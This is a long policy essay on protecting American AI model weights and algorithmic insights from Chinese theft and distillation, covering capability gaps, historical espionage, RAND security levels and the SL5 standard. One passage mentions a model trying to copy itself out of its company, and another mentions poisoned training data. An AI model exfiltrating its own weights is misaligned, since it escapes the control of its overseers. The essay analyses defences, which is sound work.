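A Western decision to stop releasing model weights would protect unreleased models, but it would not remove copies already on Chinese computers or affect the models Chinese companies publish. It would also make some American developers more dependent on Chinese models, as Sequoia Capital warns, though the venture capital firm has an interest in cheap models for the companies it funds.

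### Researchers who change employer

Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of the Chinese technology company Tencent, previously worked for OpenAI. His move was not theft, because researchers may lawfully change employers and take their general skills and experience with them. They may not disclose trade secrets or take confidential files, as Linwei Ding did when he copied Google's documents.

Much of what a researcher like Yao knows is already public. Before joining OpenAI, he published ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. But anyone who works at a frontier company also learns which promising ideas failed, how large an experiment has to be before its result is trustworthy, and when to give up on a training run. This experience can save a new employer months, even if the researcher never reveals a secret.

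Toner notes that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. These secrets can be hard to distinguish from general experience. An engineer who advises a new team against a certain design may be drawing on general judgement or on a confidential experiment he remembers, and he may not know which.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It tentatively attributes this partly to pay, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A policy that drove more of these researchers back to China would send it the know-how the policy was supposed to protect.

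### What each kind of restriction could affect

A norm of silence would mainly affect publication. Researchers could leave a method out of a paper, and companies could say less about why a new model works. The norm would also cover conversations with former colleagues who now work in China. It would have almost no effect on distillation, because paying customers would still get the model's answers even if its developers were discreet.

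A security programme protects weights, internal documents and unpublished experiments. It would not stop customers from seeing a model's outputs, and it cannot erase what a departing employee remembers. A company could limit what employees know by telling each researcher only what their work requires, though teams that cannot compare results tend to work more slowly.

Access rules are the main tool against distillation. A company can check customers' identities more carefully, hide its models' reasoning or give suspected distillers worse answers. It can also keep its best model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. None of these measures affects a published paper, a downloaded model or a researcher who takes a job in Shenzhen. Preventing such a move would require restrictions on the researcher.

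Access rules have so far worked only partly, even against distillation. According to ASIS International, a House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users and firms had kept their access after American companies tightened their controls in response to DeepSeek. Lawfare expects the government's planned countermeasures to help somewhat but not to stop distillation. Stricter checks also affect legitimate customers. Toner warned that a campaign against distillation could divert staff from more serious threats, such as Chinese hackers who use American models in their attacks.

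## How much stolen knowledge helps

Keeping a secret from China is worthwhile only if China would gain much from having it. Chinese models are close behind American ones, but the size of the gap is poor evidence of how much stolen secrets would help, because companies can stay close behind their competitors without stealing anything.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model. By this measure, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model in the world between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

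"Not clearly better" is a standard generous to open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The real gap may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and American companies do not always release their best models.

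Epoch was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because the best open-weight models were Chinese. When Epoch compared the countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The institute also used longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that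 test GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best American models at hacking.

Overall, the institute estimated that the two models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. It warned that the results do not show whether Chinese developers will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different measure of hacking ability.

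Other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours says the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

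All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models it keeps private. If its intelligence services were secretly running a stolen model, it would not show up in these estimates.

### Following without stealing

A company can learn a lot just from seeing that something works, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its announcement, although little about it was public. Some of the companies that followed o1 with their own reasoning models used several times less compute.

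Chinese companies also have good ideas of their own. DeepSeek developed a widely admired design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Some people argue that a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive, because they have to find ways to save compute that a richer company can ignore. Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese companies an overall advantage in research, since testing a new idea often takes a lot of compute and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers.

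Distillation shortens the gap further, although estimates of its effect are uncertain. A six-month gap therefore doesn't show whether a Chinese company has used spies, because it could get that close by following American announcements, distilling American models and doing good research of its own. A Chinese model that used an unpublished American method outsiders could not have guessed would be better evidence of theft, but even then parallel discovery would be hard to rule out.

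### What an algorithmic lead is worth

A simple calculation shows roughly how much compute stolen algorithmic insights could save. Suppose American companies' algorithms are six months ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese company would need 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as much compute as an American one to train an equally good model. If algorithms now improve sixfold a year, as a later estimate suggests, it would need the square root of six, or about 2.4, times as much.

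A thief who got all the missing insights and could use them immediately would therefore gain as much as if he had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many chips. That is a large gain, but the United States also has more chips than China.

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary widely. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Just Security, an American journal of national security law and policy, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%, a ratio of just over five to one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also uses a fivefold advantage.

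The figure of 16 may be more recent, or it may count different chips. It also fits the same article's claim that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models and is equivalent to having four times as many chips. Four is halfway to 16 on a multiplicative scale, since four times four is 16. The figures of four and 16 may therefore come from the same calculation, in which case neither is independent evidence for the other. The table uses both 16 and five.

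| American advantage in compute | Value of a six-month algorithmic lead | Advantage in effective compute before theft | Advantage after theft of every insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 1.7 times | 27 times | 16 times |
| 16 times | 2.4 times | 39 times | 16 times |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | 8 times | 5 times |
| 5 times | 2.4 times | 12 times | 5 times |

Even if China stole every American insight, it would still have at most a fifth of the American compute. Aschenbrenner thought a year's worth of stolen insights would cancel the effect of the export controls, which he guessed had tripled the price of compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls raise the price by only about 60%, so six months of stolen insights would offset them. But it also says Chinese companies spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. China could therefore make up for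 the higher price and still be far behind, because much of its compute shortage comes from having less money to spend.

### What stolen weights add

If China stole a model's weights, it would have a copy as good as the original, which would directly close the gap for that model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also reveal some of the insights that went into them.

Running a stolen model still takes chips. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, China uses one as a workforce of automated researchers. If each copy needs the same chips in both countries, a country with a fifth of the compute can run a fifth as many researchers, and one with a sixteenth can run a sixteenth as many. China might still make rapid progress, but the American company could make more progress with the same model and would probably already be training the next one.

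Some uses need very little compute. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85 at advertised prices. An intelligence service could make thousands of hacking attempts with a stolen model for less than the salaries of a few engineers. The chip shortage therefore offers some protection against a rival that wants to automate AI research or sell the model to millions of customers, but almost none against one that wants to break into a power company.

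### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that American algorithms are six months ahead because American models are six months ahead, but a model can also be better because its developer used more compute. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China's shortage of compute alone should put it about 13 months behind. Since the actual gap is about half that, Chinese companies must already get more out of each chip than the estimate assumed. If the whole gap comes from compute, there may be few insights left worth stealing.

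However, the calculation covers only the final training of a model, and AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments. Suppose a Chinese company uses two thirds of its compute for experiments and one third for final training. If stolen results let it skip half the experiments, it could double the compute for final training, in addition to gaining from any improvement in the method itself. A list of failed ideas could therefore be as valuable as a successful idea, because it would show the company which experiments to skip.

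An average rate of progress also hides large differences between insights. Besides making training cheaper, some let models do things they could not do before, as reasoning methods did. According to Epoch AI, innovations such as the transformer also save more on larger models. A company with few chips would therefore gain less from a stolen insight of this kind than the company that discovered it.

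We can compare the calculation with two real models. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, a score of 148, which is well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, eleven times as many as the roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ Moonshot used. Ordinary algorithmic progress over six months would explain only a factor of 1.7 to 2.4.

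Theft could explain some of the difference, but so could distillation, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of. Moonshot may also have trained its model with the tests in mind. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", so the true ratio may be much smaller. Still, the comparison shows that a follower can save far more compute than the average trend suggests, at least as measured by tests.

### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

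The calculation also assumes that a thief can use whatever he takes. But people cannot fully put some skills and judgement into words, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and spies cannot easily get it by copying documents.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a country using stolen science. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core to start a chain reaction. Soviet scientists copied this design for their first test on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

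The design also helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western Allies had tried to buy up. The simpler type of bomb, which shoots one piece of uranium into another, needs uranium-235, and separating enough of it from the poorer ore that remained would have been slow and expensive. Poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb works only with the more difficult design, which the spies had supplied.

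Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that the Soviet Union would have needed two or three more years without it. Soviet physicists were among the best in the world and would have succeeded eventually. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, considers it an open question whether espionage saved any time. Soviet scientists laboriously checked what the spies delivered, because it might have been American disinformation and the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Gordin accepts that the material spared them much uncertainty.

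Nobody can test how long the project would have taken without the spies. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so Holloway's estimate seems closer to the truth. A few years can also matter a lot. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue that Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the United States from intervening.

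Like the Soviet physicists, Chinese AI engineers are good enough to use what spies bring them. They could also check it more easily, because a company can try a stolen training method on a small model within days. But a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

However, AI secrets lose their value much faster than nuclear secrets. A bomb built from the 1945 design was still a devastating weapon in 1949, but three years after GPT-4 came out, anyone could download Chinese models that scored far higher than it did.

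The uranium shortage shows another weakness of the calculation, which treats knowledge and chips as separate even though stolen knowledge can help a country make do with the materials it has. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google described how to make thousands of chips work as one machine. For a Chinese company with many mediocre chips, that could be more useful than a better training method.

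### East Germany's industrial spies

The bomb was an exceptional project, so we can't tell from it how much espionage usually helps. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson tried to measure this for a whole economy in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020). East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants sent home, and the economists used its records from 1970 to 1989. They matched the information to industries and checked whether those that received more of it then caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

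East German industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the average productivity gap between the two countries at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A fairly small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German level gained most.

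The spies may have concentrated on industries that the government was already trying to modernise, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. The result held when the economists accounted for several other ways technology could have reached East Germany, but they could not run an experiment. After two decades of successful spying, East Germany was still far poorer than West Germany.

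The finding about industries close to the frontier suggests that China could benefit from AI espionage more than most countries, since its companies are only months behind. The finding also fits Polanyi's idea, because people who already do similar work have most of the tacit knowledge they need to use a stolen document. But East German spies and factories both belonged to the state, which could pass a stolen document directly to the engineers who needed it. There is no public evidence that the Ministry of State Security does this for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

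### Why fighter jets are harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli emphasise the limits of copying in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany quickly caught up with Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship that had made older ones obsolete. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite the help of cyber espionage and a globalised economy.

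They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has many parts that affect one another, so a slight flaw in one can spoil the whole aircraft. Engineers learn to avoid such flaws through long experience, and much of what they learn is tacit and spread across large organisations. A spy who steals the plans does not get that knowledge. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew with Russian engines because good jet engines are hard to make.

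This argument applies best to AI hardware. Making advanced chips takes manufacturing skills that companies have built up over decades, and 80,000 Hours notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A country that stole chip designs would still need those skills and machines.

China is in a much better position to use stolen algorithmic insights, such as a training method, than it was to use plans for an F-22. Training a frontier model takes a lot of tacit skill, as building a fighter jet does, but Chinese companies train large models themselves and already have much of that skill. They still lack practice with the very largest training runs, which they can get only with more chips.

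Tacit knowledge gives the least protection to model weights. A country that stole a model's weights could run as many copies as its chips allowed without knowing how the developer trained the model, and would need that knowledge only to build a better one. If it stole an F-22, by contrast, it would have one aircraft and would still need to learn how to build the next.

Even this limit could weaken as AI systems take over more of AI research. A model that can choose good experiments and recognise a failing training run has some of the judgement that now exists only in researchers' heads, and anyone who stole its weights would get that judgement too.

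## What secrecy can achieve and what it costs

A company can keep a model's weights in a guarded building, but the people who know how it trained the model take that knowledge with them when they leave, so RAND has published a separate guide to protecting each. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies, and lists 38 kinds of attack that could help a thief get the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the method to algorithmic insights and listed 44 kinds of attack.

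### Five classes of attacker

Both studies sort attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and define a security level to match each class. Each level adds to the protections of the levels below it. The table gives a few typical measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Added protection for weights | Added protection for insights |
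|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Sensitive research only for the teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard | Formal compartments, no personal devices |
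| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how much data can leave | Encryption between compartments, limits on travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence | No remote work, nobody in two top compartments |

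The most capable states can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 ones. Level 4 security should usually be enough for an American AI company that the Ministry of State Security treats as one target among many, but a company that Beijing makes a top priority needs level 5. Attention hazards therefore matter in practice, because a rival that becomes more interested in AI may spend up to a hundred times as much on a single theft.

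Even for level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it thought that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that nobody could use products then on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and no company is publicly known to have tested them against a real class 5 operation.

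The attacks range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking into buildings. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if someone has left a copy on a less secure server.

### A file and a sentence

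Weights are easier to protect than insights mainly because weight files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and hardware limits the only outgoing connection to one gigabyte a day. A thief who controlled every computer inside the network would still need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to send the weights out, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

A 100-character sentence would take about a hundredth of a second to send over the same connection. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would take about an hour as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. Cutting the limit a thousandfold, to one megabyte a day, would raise the time for the weights to almost 5,500 years, but the sentence would still take only nine seconds, and an employee could memorize it instead of sending it.

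The limit also restricts how the company can use its own model. At six characters a word, a gigabyte holds about 170 million words, plenty for a few thousand researchers. But sending 1,000 words a day to each of a million customers takes six gigabytes a day. At that limit, the thief could get the whole file out in 333 days, or in 83 if he first compressed it to a quarter of its size.

This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. The first group seems right about models a company uses only for its own research, while the second has a better case about models it sells to the public. The limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building in either case, so a company also needs physical security.

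### Dividing up what people know

No single file contains a company's algorithmic insights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their protections around compartmentalisation, which divides secrets among separate groups and lets each employee know only what their group needs. This reduces the number of places where a secret exists and the number of people who know all the secrets.

Suppose 1,000 employees all know a company's twenty best methods, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking what he knows in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is about 63%, and a single leak can give away all twenty. If the company instead divides its staff into twenty groups of 50, each knowing one method, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63%, but each leaker can give away only one method, and the chance of losing any particular method falls to about 5%.

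In practice, secrets are hard to divide into compartments, because an engineer often has to understand several methods to make any one of them work. Compartments are still the main defence against a spy planted by a foreign intelligence service, because they limit how much the spy can reach.

The study's findings about attackers come largely from a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten specialists attended in person and ten joined remotely. They rated attacks that exploit people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. For example, anyone can listen when an engineer says too much at a conference, and a former employee can recall how a model works without any equipment. Of the six kinds of attack the study added to the earlier list, five involve former staff or ways of watching,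 overhearing or questioning people.

These ratings are opinions, but Ding's case supports them, since he used ordinary office software and his own legitimate access. The workshop participants were less qualified to judge the downsides of protection. Several specialized in security engineering or human intelligence, but only one was an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety.

### Working life at levels 4 and 5

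Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to disrupt daily work very little, and suspect that many AI companies already meet them. Level 3 resembles practice at defence contractors. Employees keep their desks clear, sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment and don't use memory sticks, while software monitors for unusual behaviour.

At level 4, the rules cover employees' private lives as well as their work. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict policies on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They pass a biometric check to enter sensitive areas and are screened when they leave, and they work without wireless internet or AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The company makes them take holidays, partly because irregularities may show up while they are away.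 It may also plant false information in documents to trace leaks.

Level 5 bans all remote work on protected insights. Staff need a government clearance or equivalent, face further limits on travel and may have to live on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. According to the study, this last rule is especially difficult for AI companies, whose researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects.

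A company can protect different things at different levels. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought spies were much more likely to try to steal the weights.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest security level into requirements for buildings, chips and staff. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, and published a first draft (version 0.1) a year later. The draft's acknowledgements list security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, but this does not commit either company to the standard.

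The design puts one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet and runs the company's research. It can link several sites, but all traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw. The outer network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can read the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and each company sets its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

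The rooms have shielding against radio signals and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Before granting either of the top two clearances, the company interviews the candidate and people who know the candidate. It rescreens holders of the highest clearance every 13 months.

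Much of this still doesn't exist. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor to keep a model's memory private, and chipmakers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Fixing this means redesigning the chips before production, which takes years. Nobody has a reliable way to detect text that an adversary has planted in training data to corrupt a model. It is also unclear whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

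The draft's ban on network connections between enclaves could also limit the size of training runs. Data centres in different places would have to exchange large files on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly as an automated researcher for its own staff, but it is much less suitable for one that sells the same model to millions of people. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who leads the task force, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that it was still an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all at level 5. The task force wants American companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's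 team is now building prototypes of such data centres with AI companies.

### Where the companies stand

In her talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4, and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, which did not publish their levels, and they have had time to improve since.

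*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of precautions the company requires for its more dangerous models. The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad techniques not aimed at a particular target. This is roughly RAND's level 3, and it would not cover a Chinese operation designed specifically to steal from Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need protection against such operations later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

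Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the recommendations name RAND's level 4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. He was surprised that Anthropic did not clearly commit to following these recommendations itself.

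The roadmap sets dates for projects, not for reaching RAND levels. In May 2026 Anthropic set target dates of September for experimental security research and July 2027 for a further security goal. It said the world's best-resourced attackers might target it at some point. On 19 October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and announced that it had built an automated system for testing its own defences, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

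Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection from about security level 2 to about level 4, with the highest for models that can do AI research with almost no human help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of securing model weights, criticised DeepMind for planning only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. Nevo thinks competition discourages companies from doing more, because one that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals do not. Companies also have less financial reason to stop a foreign state from hiding a way into their systems for use in a future war, because this doesn't hurt their profits in peacetime.

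Anthropic thinks AI could automate its research as early as the beginning of 2027, according to Mowshowitz, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for level 5 security in 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the industry will probably not reach level 5 before AI automates AI research unless it changes course. If automation comes that early and the task force meets its target, companies will have the models most worth stealing at least a year before they have the best protection.

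### Slower research

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much strict secrecy slows AI research. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that levels 4 and 5 cost a lot, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach level 5, thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubts that the best engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

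If security slows a company's research by 10%, the company falls about five weeks behind over a year, which is worthwhile if it saves a six-month lead. But if security cuts the speed of research in half, the company loses six months in a year, as much as the lead it was trying to protect. Aschenbrenner assumed a 10% loss when he defended strict security, and his argument is much weaker if the real figure is 40% or 50%.

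People who favour strict security can reply that only part of a company needs it. In the SL5 design, researchers and AI systems can quickly try out new code in the outer network, in confined environments that cannot read the weights. A company can also prepare the buildings and chips now but keep working normally until a model is dangerous enough to justify strict security. This reply is convincing for weights but less so for insights, because the people who need to exchange ideas could also leak them.

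### Foreign staff and the China Initiative

American AI companies depend heavily on people from other countries. Among leading researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted by a major AI conference in 2022, MacroPolo found that 38% were from China and 37% from the United States. It assigned countries by first degree, so some of those "from China" may now be American citizens. The figures also include universities and are four years old. Still, a rule that admitted only people with American first degrees would have excluded 63% of this group.

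Thiergart says that foreign citizens may be irreplaceable in critical positions at companies, and that US government clearances take too long for the industry. She would welcome anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass a new kind of vetting. Excluding such people could also send their know-how to China.

A campaign against espionage can put a whole group under suspicion, as the US Department of Justice's China Initiative showed. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also brought cases against academics, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions rather than for passing on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts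 Institute of Technology.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that prejudice had influenced the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping cases under that name had helped create the impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Prosecutors did not need a special programme to pursue technology theft. They charged Ding two years after the initiative had ended, on evidence of what he had done with Google's files. Defenders of the initiative can point to real spies such as Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer whom a jury convicted in November 2021 of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, but his case did not need a special programme either.

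A company can likewise base its vetting on what a job gives access to, as the SL5 draft does. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company could reduce the number of people with access to weights to the low tens. If it could, a company with 3,000 employees would need to apply its strictest checks to about 1% of them. But even neutral rules can affect staff unequally. The draft requires staff at the third clearance level and above to report foreign contacts, which someone whose parents live in Shanghai would have to do far more often than someone whose family lives in Ohio.

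### Less outside scrutiny

Strict security makes it harder to study whether a model is safe. Researchers who investigate what happens inside a model usually try something, look at the result and try something else. They need the weights, so the SL5 draft puts their work in the enclaves, where it forbids interactive programming and requires every piece of code to be tested and signed. An outside academic would also need an escort and might not be allowed to publish the findings.

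Outsiders can also catch mistakes that a company's own staff have missed or prefer not to mention. Strict security gives a company an excuse, of the kind Toner warned about, to hide an embarrassing test result.

The best reply is that a company can disclose its risks while keeping its weights and methods secret, since the safety disclosures Toner wants contain few trade secrets. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This is better than no outside review, but a few approved reviewers will miss some problems that thousands of independent researchers might find.

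Security can also help with safety. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. For example, a limit on outgoing data works the same way against both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their security measures. Employees who can safely report a danger have less reason to leak documents.

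### What rivals imagine

A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Georgy Flyorov was right to infer a bomb project from missing physics papers, but such inferences can also be wrong. Chinese officials could see a guarded data centre in satellite images without knowing whether the researchers inside were testing a model's safety or racing to build a superintelligence.

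Such uncertainty could lead Beijing to speed up its own work or to attack. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI does much of the research, because a company that loses weeks or months then might never catch up. A government that overestimates its rival's progress could decide to act while it thinks it can still catch up.

People who favour secrecy can answer that weak security is also dangerous, since it invites both theft and sabotage. China has less to gain from attacking a well-defended company. The US government could also be open about intentions without revealing how to train a model. It could tell Beijing what its companies' strongest data centres are for, or let inspectors check one agreed fact. This answer doesn't work for people who would also keep forecasts and goals secret, because Beijing would need that information to be reassured.

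### Delay and denial

Secrecy denies China a piece of information only if China can neither steal it nor work it out. More often it only delays China, usually by less than the strength of the defences would suggest. Suppose Chinese engineers would take six months to discover a training method themselves, but spies could deliver it in one. Security that kept the spies out for ten years would delay China by only five months.

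The same limit applies to weights. The best Chinese models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best American ones. Perfect protection for an American model would therefore keep comparable abilities from China for roughly half a year, or longer if leaks and distillation explain part of China's speed. A company could let out as much as 11 gigabytes of data a day and still prevent the theft of a complete two-terabyte file for six months. That cap would be much easier to work under than one gigabyte a day.

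Half a year matters little for a model that writes slightly better marketing copy, but a great deal for one that can break into power stations, provided that the operators use the time to fix their systems. It could matter most for a model that can do AI research by itself, if progress then becomes as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. The last two kinds of model are the strongest candidates for levels 4 and 5.

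Insights vary much more in how long they keep their value. Some last only a few weeks, so it makes little sense to reorganise a company to protect them. A method that nobody else is likely to find for a year or two deserves its own small compartment. The highest security levels take years to build, so a company that starts now will mostly be protecting methods its researchers have yet to invent. For existing methods, the useful measures are those the company can introduce in weeks or months, such as telling fewer people and taking away memory sticks.

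A government that plans a new restriction on chip sales needs secrecy only until the restriction takes effect. Keeping quiet about the general importance of AI no longer delays China much. Delaying a safety warning does harm.
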